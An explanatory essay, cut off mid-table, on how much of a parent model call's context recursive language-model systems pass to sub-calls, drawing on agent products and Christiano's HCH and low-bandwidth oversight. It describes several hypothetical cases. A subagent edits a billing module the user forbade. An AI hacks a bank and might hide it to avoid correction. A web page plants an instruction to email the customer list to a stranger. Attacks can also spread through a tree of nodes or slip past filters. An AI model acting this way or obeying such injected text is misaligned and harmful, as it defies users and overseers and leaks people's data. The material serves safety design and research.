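# How much of the parent's context to pass to sub-calls in recursive language-model systems

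## What a sub-call sees of the task it belongs to

A recursive language-model system is a program in which a language model does part of its work by calling a language model again. A model call is one run of the model, from the text it reads to the text it writes, and a sub-call is a model call started by another model call. The call that delegates is the parent, and the call it delegates to is the child. Children can delegate too, so one user request may produce a call tree. Examples of these systems include coding assistants that use sub-calls to search a codebase, research tools that split a question among several searchers, and "recursive language models", which read a long document by passing pieces of it to sub-calls.

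A model call can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces its output. After an hour's work, a parent's context may hold the user's messages, dozens of files, the output of many commands and the model's own notes on all of them, while a new child's context may hold one paragraph. Each time a parent calls a child, somebody has to choose how much of the parent's text to include. Engineers and AI safety theorists have approached that choice from opposite starting points.

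### How a delegation runs

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents in detail how its coding agent, Claude Code, delegates a side task. Suppose the parent needs to run a test suite whose output would fill thousands of lines. It writes a brief, which describes the task for the child. The surrounding software starts the child in a new context containing the brief and some fixed material. The child, called a subagent because it can use tools over many steps, reads files and runs commands until it has finished. Only its final report goes back, so the parent reads the names of the failing tests while the full output stays in the child's context. By default, subagents can be nested up to three layers below the main conversation.

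Context isolation means running a child in its own context, without the parent's history. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a child as a tuple (I, C, T, M) of instruction, context, tools and model. The tuple separates what the child has to do (I) from the information it has to work with (C), which a single written prompt easily mixes. In this system, the parent fills in all four parts anew for each child. The child returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages if the work failed.

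A child has five possible ways of learning about the larger task:

- Standing instructions, which the system gives to every child of a certain kind, whatever the job. In Claude Code these are the child's own system prompt and, for most children, the project's CLAUDE.md files, where a team writes down its rules. Two built-in research agents, Explore and Plan, start without those files, which keeps research fast and cheap.
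- The brief. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that it state the exact question, the files and tools the child may use, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty.
- Copied history: some or all of the parent's conversation, word for word or in summary.
- Shared files and stores. Parent and child usually work on the same codebase, so a warning at the top of a file reaches any child that opens the file. Some systems add a searchable memory that outlasts any single context.
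- Questions back to the parent. Claude Code gives some children a messaging tool and a list of the agents they can write to, with the main conversation among them. In many simpler designs the child reports once, at the end, and has no way to ask anything before that.

The brief includes a fact only if the parent predicts that the child will need it. A search or a question can supply a missing fact only if the child has some sign that it is missing. Standing instructions and copied history don't require the parent to predict what the child will need when it delegates, but they add a lot of irrelevant text.

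### Four policies and a protected module

Systems differ in which of these channels they open, and the main designs come down to four policies.

| Policy | What the child gets from the parent |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | The brief and the standing instructions, and nothing else |
| Fork | A copy of the parent's whole context |
| Curated handoff | The parts of the parent's context that someone or something has selected for it |
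| Fetch on demand | Little at the start, with the means to look up more |

Claude Code offers both fresh starts and forks. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compares fresh start, curated handoff and fork in one experiment. Fetch on demand is older than today's agents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person answering a question about a hundred-page design document should look at small parts of it as needed.

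An invented example shows how the policies differ. A user starts a session on an online shop's code and writes in the second message that the module `billing/` must not change, because an auditor has just approved it. An hour later, the user asks for every timestamp in the shop to use UTC, the global reference time, instead of local time. By then the parent has read forty files. It has also concluded that the order database already stores UTC, then found that it does not. The parent now delegates the work with the brief "find every function that writes a timestamp in local time, switch it to UTC, run the tests, and list the files you changed". One of those functions is in `billing/`.

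Under a fresh start, the child finds that function and changes it, and the tests pass. The user's second message exists only in the parent's history, which the child cannot read, so nothing in the child's context showed that the edit was wrong. The user could have prevented this by putting the rule in the standing instructions, or the parent could have repeated it in the brief. Anthropic recommends restating such a rule when delegating, and uses "ignore the `vendor/` directory" as the example. The advice is sound, but following it requires the parent to recall one sentence from forty files ago and notice that a rule about billing applies to a job about clocks.

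A forked child has the user's sentence word for word, but it also has the parent's wrong conclusion about the database, a few pages before the correction. If the child acts on this stale state, meaning a conclusion the parent has since replaced, it will skip functions that need the change. A fork also doesn't guarantee that the child receives the rule, because it copies only what remains in the parent's context. Long sessions outgrow the model's context window, and the software then cuts or summarises the older part. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemaClaw*, which describes their open-source agent framework, that cutting by age discards early constraints that still apply. A careless summary can also lose them, and nothing signals the loss.

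In a curated handoff, what the sub-call sees depends on the selector, which may be the parent, another model or an ordinary program. The selector might pass on the list of modules that handle dates and the corrected finding about the database. It is less certain to pass on the rule about `billing/`, because the rule looks irrelevant until someone discovers that the billing code writes timestamps, and that discovery is part of the delegated job. A selector that forwards every prohibition the user has stated would include the rule, but one that picks passages by topic would probably miss it.

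Fetching context on demand moves the same difficulty to the child. A child with a search tool over the parent's conversation could find the rule with a single search for "billing" before the edit, but nothing in the brief suggests making that search. The child would need a habit of checking for restrictions before it changes a file, or a standing instruction to do so.

A more capable child would do better, but only up to a point. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have to prepare context for machines because machines are poor at filling in what a speaker leaves unsaid, which human listeners do by drawing on shared knowledge and the situation. Models have become better at this, and a strong child might guess that billing code is delicate and mention the edit in its report. But it still could not work out that this user had forbidden the edit, and neither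 could a skilled human contractor who had missed the first meeting.

The problem gets worse with depth, because a fresh child that was not given the rule cannot include it in the briefs if it splits its job among three children of its own. In Claude Code, a fork cannot create further forks, so even a child with the complete history must restate the rule for any helper it starts.

### Why systems do not simply copy everything

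The fork does best in this example, but builders have good reasons not to fork every child. One is context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows longer. It appears well before the context is full, even on tasks that are no harder than they were at shorter lengths.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks of constant difficulty and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew. The loss varies a good deal by task. For questions about documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median drop of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Recent models still show the effect. In *General Decision Models* (2026), both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lose accuracy as the context grows, in tests that start at only 4,000 tokens.

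*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through long searches for hard-to-find facts. The models often gave up, or returned wrong answers while admitting doubt in their reasoning, long before they ran out of context space. This happened more often as traces of failed attempts built up in the context, even among runs of similar length. Telling the models to keep searching barely helped. This is the finding most directly relevant to forks, because a fork of a struggling parent starts with all those traces in its context. However, the study measured single agents and did not test forks.

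Withholding the parent's context can also be useful in itself. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh child for reviewing code because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the conversation that produced the code. Without that conversation's context, a fresh reviewer of the timestamp job might catch the error about the database, but it would not object to the edit in `billing/`.

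### HCH: a tree of narrow views

The narrow view appeared in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, before any of these products existed. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised process in which a person receives a question and may put sub-questions to a machine. The machine answers each one exactly as that same person would if they also had such a machine. This creates an endless tree of copies of one person, each with their own question, passing answers upward. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) illustrates it with Rosa, whose problem is too large for her working memory and her lifetime. She gives parts of it to copies of herself, who give parts of their work to further copies. Each combines the answers from below before reporting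 to the one above.

Nobody can run an endless tree of people, so iterated amplification, a procedure set out by Christiano and colleagues, uses a trained model in their place. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, so its copies are slightly better in the next round. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person has to supply only a small share of the examples. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person and covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Models trained this way learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary training on correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people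 can split real problems at all.

Each node sees little of the overall task partly because its time is limited. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a research organisation that tried such trees with human participants, starts from a person who has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 fast copies, each of whom also has 15 minutes. No one in that tree can read a long history, so the work has to consist of "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who do not know the big picture. Ought also argues that teaching a model to deliberate requires records of people doing it in explicit steps, and that the only concrete way it knows to get them is to break thinking into many little tasks with narrow contexts. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), its software enforced this by limiting the number of characters that could enter and leave each participant's workspace. Low-bandwidth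 oversight, a stricter version of HCH, added a safety motive. It lets a node read only inputs from a small fixed set, so that no input can corrupt it.

In the shop example, it matters that an HCH node only returns an answer, while a coding subagent may have permission to edit files. If a node that wasn't told about the auditor proposes a new version of the billing function, a higher node that knows the rule can discard the proposal. A subagent that can edit files will already have made the change by the time its parent reads the report.

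Engineers and theorists both have arguments for small contexts, the engineers to protect accuracy and the theorists to keep harmful input out. But people who run such systems report children misreading their tasks or repeating each other's work because their briefs were too short. This leaves open which of the four policies gives the best work, which is the safest, and whether they are the same one. Safety is complicated to judge. Suppose the parent in the shop example had also read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. A fork would pass the child both that instruction and the user's rule about `billing/`, while a fresh start would pass neither.

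## Low-bandwidth oversight in HCH: limiting what each node may read

The hidden instruction in that web page is what Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* (2018) calls an attack, a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. Cooperative, or "corrigible", behaviour here means being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. The nodes of HCH are people, so the attacks he has in mind are threats, trickery, and arguments clever enough to persuade someone to commit sabotage. He calls the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members security amplification. He proposes to solve it by letting each node read so little that an attack will not fit.

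The alignment researcher William Saunders named that solution in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A high-bandwidth overseer is a node that has between 15 minutes and a day for its task and may read as much of its input as it can in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a finite set, but can pass other data along without looking at it. Saunders had mostly pictured high-bandwidth nodes until he noticed that Christiano's security argument needs low-bandwidth ones.

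### One corrupted node among thousands

Suppose some input can turn a node against the task. A node may come across it by chance, or an adversary may plant it in the original question. The corrupted node can then put the same input into its answer to its parent and its questions to its children. Since every node is a copy of the same person, the input will work on those nodes too.

A larger tree also gives the first corruption more chances to happen. If each node has the same small probability p of going wrong, independently of the rest, then the probability that at least one of n nodes goes wrong is

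1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, a tree of 1,000 nodes has about a 10% chance of containing a corrupted node. At 10,000 nodes the chance is about 63%, and at 100,000 nodes the chance that no node is corrupted is only about 1 in 22,000. The value of p is only an illustration, but a risk that is negligible in one node becomes a near certainty in a large enough tree.

Voting deals with random failures. If three copies answer each question and each fails with probability p = 0.0001, a majority fails on about three in 100 million questions. The chance of a bad majority anywhere among 10,000 questions drops to 0.03%. Christiano calls this reliability amplification and thinks it is probably achievable. It doesn't help against an attack, because an argument that corrupts one copy of a person will corrupt every copy who hears it, so the failures are no longer independent. The same is true of sub-calls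 that run on the same language model.

### Splitting questions until each piece is simple

Christiano's remedy rests on two hopes: that simple questions are safe to read, and that a group can answer any complicated question by way of simpler ones. To make "simple" precise, he imagines drawing questions at random by a mixture of well-meaning strategies. Some draws are strings of random characters, some are about events in the person's own life, and half are sub-questions that come up while answering another random question. Write µ(Q) for the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

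k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question of complexity 20 turns up about once in a million draws.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further. If k₀ is smaller than k_A, a group can break a question that would be dangerous for any one member into safe pieces, each with complexity below k_A. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds of grouping, the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

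All this depends on splitting a question into simpler ones. The sub-question "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for some event, might come up in answering whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and many other questions. Suppose each question has N sub-questions. Half of the time, the random process picks a sub-question of a random question, so the probability of drawing the sub-question Q′ is at least the total probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2N. Q′ is then simpler than the question Q it came from if Q's probability is less than 1/(2N) of that total. With 16 sub-questions per question, the threshold is 1 in 32, or five bits.

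Someone who reads only the sub-question must not be able to guess the parent's question with better than 1-in-32 odds. Christiano's argument depends on this condition, but an engineer who wants a child to respond sensibly to surprises will deliberately break it by explaining the larger task.

Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity, and he expected someone to find a better one. He had reasons to hope that sub-questions would usually meet the condition, but no proof.

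### Passing data along unread

Christiano proposed a procedure for splitting questions called meta-execution, in which no node reads the whole input. Each node reads a short message containing placeholders, such as [x], which point to data the node can pass to other nodes without reading it.

He illustrates it with an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In an ordinary tree, anyone can break a node by putting the phrase in a question. Under meta-execution, the node receives only "the string with list of characters [x]". It asks other nodes to group the characters into words and gets back a message about a sentence with a list of words. A few steps later, the message is "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". One node learns that [y] means not satisfying some property [z], and another learns that [z] is about performing some action [w]. The tree can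 now use the sentence's meaning, though no single node has read the three words together. An attacker must get some node to write the phrase itself, and the nodes can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

Very persuasive bad arguments are harder to defuse, because the tree eventually has to judge the argument, and taking its sentences apart won't do that. Christiano suggests judging it in steps, with questions such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?", where the node sees the form of the step but not its content. He says this might fail if an argument convinces a person, the record of their evaluation is also convincing, and so is the record of how they evaluated that record. More rounds of checking would not make such an argument harder to find. He had trouble constructing a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much checking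 should count as an attack.

The complete scheme has four steps:

1. Fix a finite set of messages that a node may read. The limit applies to the original question and also to every answer that comes back from a child.
2. Replace everything outside the set with placeholders, which nodes pass along unread.
3. Check how the person responds to the messages in the set, and train or instruct them better wherever a message causes trouble.
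4. Build the tree only from nodes that keep to the set.

Saunders points out that once the set of messages is finite, somebody can show the person every message in advance and write down each reply. The resulting lookup table gives the same replies, so it can replace the person. Anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could plan a software project should doubt low-bandwidth HCH equally, because whatever intelligence it has comes from how the calls fit together.

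The equivalence also explains the scheme's appeal, since people can inspect a table entry by entry and no unforeseen input can reach it. However, *Nuances with ascription universality* notes that a training process might produce something like a lookup table that does no scheming of its own but still contains unsafe entries.

The question of universality is whether simple nodes can combine to form a very capable system. Christiano asks whether a large enough group of these "impoverished" overseers, each able to answer only the billion most common questions, could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck at some level. His later *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define one version of the property, in which a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH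 has this property.

### Twenty-seven bits

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on a finite set of 10⁸ random questions not to contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He did not know where in between the attacks would start. He imagined the person reading the questions as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every danger anyone could think of.

His figures are numbers of random draws, while Saunders treats them as sizes of the input set. The two readings are roughly compatible. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

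The lower figure is based on how many questions a team could test. One person producing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people can produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that testers who made some effort to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a modest team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. The lookup table requires a written reply to each of 100 million messages, which would take 500 person-years at the same pace. That is expensive but possible. For 10³⁰ messages, it would take more than 10²⁴ person-years.

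Picking one item out of a set of N takes log₂ N bits, which gives about 27 bits for the smaller set and 100 for the larger. Saunders translated the two sizes into more familiar units:

| | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess | Probably safe | Probably unsafe |
| Information in one input | About 27 bits | About 100 bits |
| Greyscale pixels, 4 bits each | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
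| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The row for typical English works out at about 2.6 bits a word, which is low. Common estimates put English at roughly one bit per letter, so five bits a word is more realistic, and that reduces the allowance to about 5 to 20 words.

Even on Saunders's figure, a 500-word brief carries about 1,300 bits, which corresponds to about 10³⁹¹ possible briefs. Christiano's guesses are rough, with 22 orders of magnitude between the safe number and the unsafe one, but the number of possible briefs exceeds the unsafe number by another 360 orders of magnitude. Starting a subagent from a short brief may be a good idea for other reasons, but this argument doesn't support it, because it covers nodes that read about one short sentence.

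Even the 27-bit limit may be too loose for a language model. Christiano's guess was about a careful human who knew to expect trouble, and a harmful instruction can be as short as seven words, such as "Email the customer list to this address."

### What a node can move without reading

A low-bandwidth node can handle far more data than it reads. If [c] is a shop's customer list and [s] is a stranger's address, a node that receives the message "send [c] to [s]" has read only four short symbols but can leak the whole list. This matters less in HCH, where a node only returns an answer, than in a system whose nodes can send email. In such a system, someone also has to decide which calls may use which data, because the bandwidth limit doesn't restrict that.

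Routing can also let a node use information it hasn't read. The parent could pass the user's sentence about `billing/` down the tree as a placeholder [r], and a node about to propose a change to file [f] could ask a child whether [r] forbids it. No node would need to read the user's messages. A low-bandwidth tree can therefore, in principle, use everything the parent knows, if someone has designed the questions needed to apply it. Some working systems also pass references instead of text, though more for cost and accuracy than for security.

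Ordinary context isolation is almost the reverse of low-bandwidth oversight, because it withholds the parent's history from the child but lets the child read every file and web page it opens in full. A coding subagent therefore starts with a short brief but is a high-bandwidth overseer from its first tool call onwards.

### Well-behaved nodes in a badly behaved tree

Christiano thinks protecting each node would not be enough, because a group of cooperative nodes could still do something harmful. For example, a node might ask "What does the user want?" and get back a representation of the user's values, then ask "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but the representation is only an approximation, and answering the second question means pursuing it as hard as possible, even where the user would object. The resulting plan might include stopping the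 user from interfering.

This example confused readers, and Christiano clarified it in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). The tree should ask what to do *given* that V is its best guess about the user's values. This lets it learn more and notice that a step such as disabling the user's controls is bad. He added that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to remain corrigible. A designer who splits tasks by hand therefore needs a theory of which splits are dangerous, and nobody had one.

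He also warned that ideas and habits that succeed inside a large group would spread through it, and that some might become powerful optimisers with aims of their own. He expected security amplification to help, because it can work on groups as well as individuals, but he found the question confusing and said the tools for analysing it were missing.

In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of his approach, and one entrant argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. One placeholder can hold the contents of a computer's memory and another the current position in it, while each node performs a single trivial step. An attacker could then supply a harmful program as data, and the nodes would run it without any of them reading anything corrupting. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano paid Eric Langlois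 $3,000 for an intuition about why security amplification is probably harder than it looks. Christiano has since said that the basic approach still seems plausible but that meta-execution alone cannot work.

### Knowledge that gets lost in the pieces

The largest award, $5,000, went to the cryptographer Wei Dai for his post and the discussion around it. His objection begins with the example of a translator who speaks French and English well. The translator has learned from many examples how sentences in the two languages correspond, but can't put most of that knowledge into words and can use it only by looking at a whole sentence. If each word of the sentence goes to a different copy of the translator, none of the copies can use that knowledge.

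Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep splitting. He expects that after enough rounds the tree may contain no knowledge of French, only advice such as consulting a dictionary. It could still learn French from outside sources if it has a good policy for using them. He concedes that outside sources bring back some of the risk, but hopes to keep that risk separate from the problem of training the agent.

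Wei Dai also applies the same reasoning to understanding requests and being helpful. People notice that a sentence is ambiguous, or guess what a user would hate, by means they can't describe either. A node that sees only fragments loses these abilities as well as its command of French. He predicts that the overseer will take everything too literally, "misinterpreting the meaning of natural language inputs without realizing it". The timestamp subagent from the shop example behaves like this when it edits `billing/`, though nothing has corrupted it.

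His example is an AI that he asks to make money, and that hacks into a bank because it doesn't know he objects to theft. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that it would count as incorrigible only if, for instance, the AI hid the hack to avoid correction. He thought a competent agent would avoid such an easy mistake, and a less competent one that stayed open to correction could recover from it. This reply defends the narrow claim that small inputs can keep an agent's intentions good, but it doesn't help a user whose money has already been stolen or whose audited code has already changed.

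In the same discussion, Saunders described a trade-off. Nodes with more information could be generally competent but start working against the user, while nodes limited to a few simple questions could keep good intentions but be too incompetent to produce good results. He was uncertain whether any limit in between would leave nodes both competent enough and well-intentioned enough.

Wei Dai asked whether people who may use none of their unspoken abilities are just "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm that somebody could program into a computer. Christiano answered that even with small inputs, a person is far more expressive than hand-written code. More importantly, he said, an explicit algorithm may be hopelessly slow, and iterated amplification is a way of training a fast model to approximate it. If amplification works at all, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would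 use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight loses part of the approach's original appeal, which was that an AI could learn to reason from humans, common sense included. Under the bandwidth limit, humans must first work out explicitly how to reason, including what makes a good answer to a philosophical question, before the AI can learn it. With high-bandwidth nodes, some of these problems could wait until a capable person in the tree encountered them.

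Images show most clearly how different such reasoning would look. A person recognises a cat at a glance, but a low-bandwidth node can take in perhaps six pixels. Christiano's answer was a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image contains. One says that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, supports this by claiming that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background, and continues with simpler and simpler claims. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. The chain of claims, read in reverse, leads from pixels to "cat". Christiano had played three rounds and believed that the honest debater can win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and they reveal little about how much computation the reasoning would take, since the debaters could see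 the whole picture and knew which pixels to argue about. A tree without such a guide would have to search for the relevant claims.

Other critics doubted that serious intellectual work could be divided into such small pieces. One forum participant imagined a scientist who needs a week to absorb all of earlier colleagues' findings and then disappears before adding anything. Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge itself across people, so that one node holds the first condition of a theory and another holds the second. He thought that anything people can formalise can be distributed this way, and that intuition is a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach. He granted that whether this works was an open question.

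### Competitiveness and filters

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, told Wei Dai in a forum exchange that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning it would fall too far behind ordinary AI systems for people to use it. He preferred to handle "weird hacky inputs" with something like filtered HCH. As the name suggests, a filter would stop dangerous inputs before they reached the nodes, which could still read freely.

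A large advantage of a filter is that nodes can still read whole sentences and whole documents. But the filter has to read the suspect text to judge it, so if it is another copy of the same person or model, an attack that works on the nodes may also work on the filter. Restricting the filter to yes or no answers limits the damage, because it then can't pass on anything it has read, though it can still let the attack through. Nobody can check a filter exhaustively, because the texts it must handle don't form a finite list that a team could get through.

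Christiano defends the tree's competitiveness by arguing that it doesn't have to be fast. The tree defines good answers and produces training data, and only the model trained on that data has to compete. Pixel-by-pixel argument would be tolerable if it happened only during training and only for a few steps at a time. But the model can't learn an ability that the tree lacks, so any abilities lost with the tacit knowledge have to come from outside sources. Wei Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between high- and low-bandwidth overseers the last time he discussed them.

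Training also introduces a new security weakness. The bandwidth limit removes weaknesses that come from the human, but Christiano has said that any weaknesses of the learning process remain. A model trained to imitate a perfectly safe table may still misbehave on an input that nobody tried. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a similar risk across several alignment proposals, that the main system will exploit the helper model used to align it. It subjectively rates the likelihood of this as medium for imitative amplification, the version in which a model learns to copy the tree's answers.

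Saunders still saw reasons to continue with high-bandwidth nodes. Training methods that target a model's worst-case behaviour might produce a secure agent even from an insecure overseer. High-bandwidth trees might also serve as a stopgap for limited tasks, if people understood how far the trees could grow before failing.

### Trying it with people

Testing whether people can work in small pieces doesn't require advanced AI, and Ought set out to do it with human participants. An infinite tree can't be run in such a test, so Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a design that caps the whole tree at n calls. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Ideally, a design would guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough to reach any achievable solution quality on any task. In one worked example, a person has to multiply 351 by 5019. Their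 workspace shows the question, the sub-questions they have asked so far and their reply once they have sent it.

Two of Ought's tests put people in roughly the position of a child node given a brief. In relay programming, programmers worked on the same problem one after another, which tested whether each could continue from what the last had left behind, as in a written handoff between agents. In the other test, people judged an argument one step at a time without following the whole. This is closer to what HCH needs, because an HCH answer depends on many local judgments and no one person checks the whole.

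Both tests far exceed the 27-bit limit. A programmer who reads a page of code and a problem statement is a high-bandwidth overseer, however short the shift. The tests can therefore give stronger evidence against Christiano's scheme than for it. Saunders argues that if high-bandwidth splitting fails, low-bandwidth splitting will fail too, because its nodes have strictly less information. But if the tests succeed, someone still has to break each piece down further, from a page to a sentence and then to a few words with placeholders, and show that the smaller pieces can still solve the problem.

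## Sub-calls that start from a short brief: misread tasks and duplicated work

Within days of each other in June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published conflicting advice on delegating to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommended them for research, while Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called its essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Both companies had found that subagents given only the parent's instructions did the wrong task or repeated work that another subagent was already doing.

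### Three searchers and a chip shortage

When a user asks Anthropic's research system a question, a lead agent plans the work and starts subagents with fresh contexts, usually three to five at a time. It then reads their findings and decides whether to start more.

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Such a short brief could refer to either topic.

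Anthropic concluded that every brief needs four things:

- an objective
- an output format
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear boundaries for the task

A good search agent can often guess a sensible format or a reliable source, but not the boundaries of its task, because those depend on what the parent has assigned to other agents. In the chip shortage example, the line missing from the brief might have been "cover carmakers in 2021 only; another agent has the current supply chain".

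Too much communication caused problems too. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries, and the agents distracted each other with too many updates. So Anthropic also gave the lead agent rules for how many subagents to start, from one for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

Despite these problems, the system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, beat Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. For example, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the lead agent split the list among subagents and answered correctly.

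The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% of questions answered correctly, or from 40% to 76%. It also mixes the effect of delegation with the effect of reading more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts, Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and a team of subagents uses many more tokens than one agent. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much short briefs hurt performance. That would require running the same team on the same questions with short and long briefs. But it shows that sub-calls that inherit none of the parent's context can still be very useful when the work consists of many separate look-ups.

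Fortune (2025) reported a Google comparison that comes closer to isolating the value of coordination. On financial-analysis tasks, a team whose coordinator directed every subagent did 80% better than a single agent. A team of agents with narrow roles and no coordinator did 57% better. Coordination therefore improved the result by about 15% (1.80 divided by 1.57), but the team without a coordinator still achieved most of the gain over a single agent.

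### Two halves of a game

Cognition's best-known example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The parent assigns one child the background, with its pipes and hitboxes (the areas where contact counts as a collision), and another child the bird. The first child builds a background that looks like Super Mario and the second draws a bird from a different game, so the two pieces don't fit together.

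Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, discussed the example in the jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Cognition draws two principles from it. The first is to share full context, including complete agent traces, which record every file an agent has read, every question it has asked and every answer it has received. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, so an agent that acts without knowing what others have decided may contradict them.

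Copying the user's original request into every brief would probably prevent the Mario background, because the name "Flappy Bird" indicates roughly what the game looks like. But Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that even when every agent has the full task, the background, the bird and the pipes still have to match in style and scale. The user never specified these details, and each child settles them while it works, so they are in neither the request nor the parent's history. Yan says that even children that have seen everything the parent saw can, if they work in parallel, choose clashing styles, call different programming interfaces or write the same code twice.

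A small calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a job leaves d choices open, and on each one two children independently make compatible choices with probability q. Then everything fits with probability

qᵈ

With 20 open choices and q = 0.9, that probability is only 12%. Children that run on the same model probably share many defaults, which would raise q, and with q = 0.99 the probability is 82%. These values are invented for illustration. The parent can raise the probability by fixing choices in the brief, which reduces d (for example, "pixel art, with a bird 34 pixels wide"), or by running the children one after another, so that the second sees what the first has decided. Yan prefers running them in sequence, although this is slower than parallel work and the growing record eventually overflows the context.

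The Flappy Bird story is weak evidence because it illustrates a mechanism without showing how often Cognition's own agents failed this way. Cognition wrote in the essay's opening, which Kellogg (2025) quotes in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, that it based its principles on "our own trial & error". Cognition and Anthropic also each recommended the kind of design they were selling. Devin was built around a single agent, and Anthropic charges by the token for models that use many more tokens when they work in teams. The most credible parts of these accounts are the admissions against the company's own interest, such as Anthropic's statement that its subagents repeated each other's searches.

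### Losing context at every handoff

Anthropic's later advice moved closer to Cognition's. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent setups, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked just as well. Some teams used separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration, and lost context at each handoff, which Anthropic compares to the game of telephone.

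In one Anthropic experiment, agents acting as the planner, implementer, tester and reviewer of a software team used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. All four roles need to know much the same things, but the tester doesn't know why the implementer made certain decisions, and the reviewer hasn't seen what the implementer explored. They have to ask, reconstruct the reasons from the code or guess. Anthropic concludes that builders should divide work by the context it needs and not by the type of work. It doesn't report how many tasks the agents did or whether the finished code was worse, so the experiment shows coordination overhead but not an effect on quality.

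Anthropic also recommends having a fresh child review code, because it doesn't share the author's assumptions. This is consistent with the previous point if the reviewer's job can be stated in full. A child that has to run the test suite and report every failure needs the code, the criteria and the tools, and Anthropic says such verifiers work well in many fields. A child that has to judge whether the implementer picked the right design also needs the alternatives the implementer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them.

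Even a simple checking task can go wrong if the brief is vague. Anthropic says the most significant failure of verification subagents is that they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Its remedy is again a better brief, which replaces "make sure it works" with an instruction to run the full test suite and report all failures.

### Three mechanisms

These cases, which builders often call "lost context", involve three different mechanisms, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

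| Mechanism | Example | Would a copy of the parent's context fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the parent knew something and left it out of the brief | The rule about `billing/` in the shop example | Yes, if the fact is still in the parent's context |
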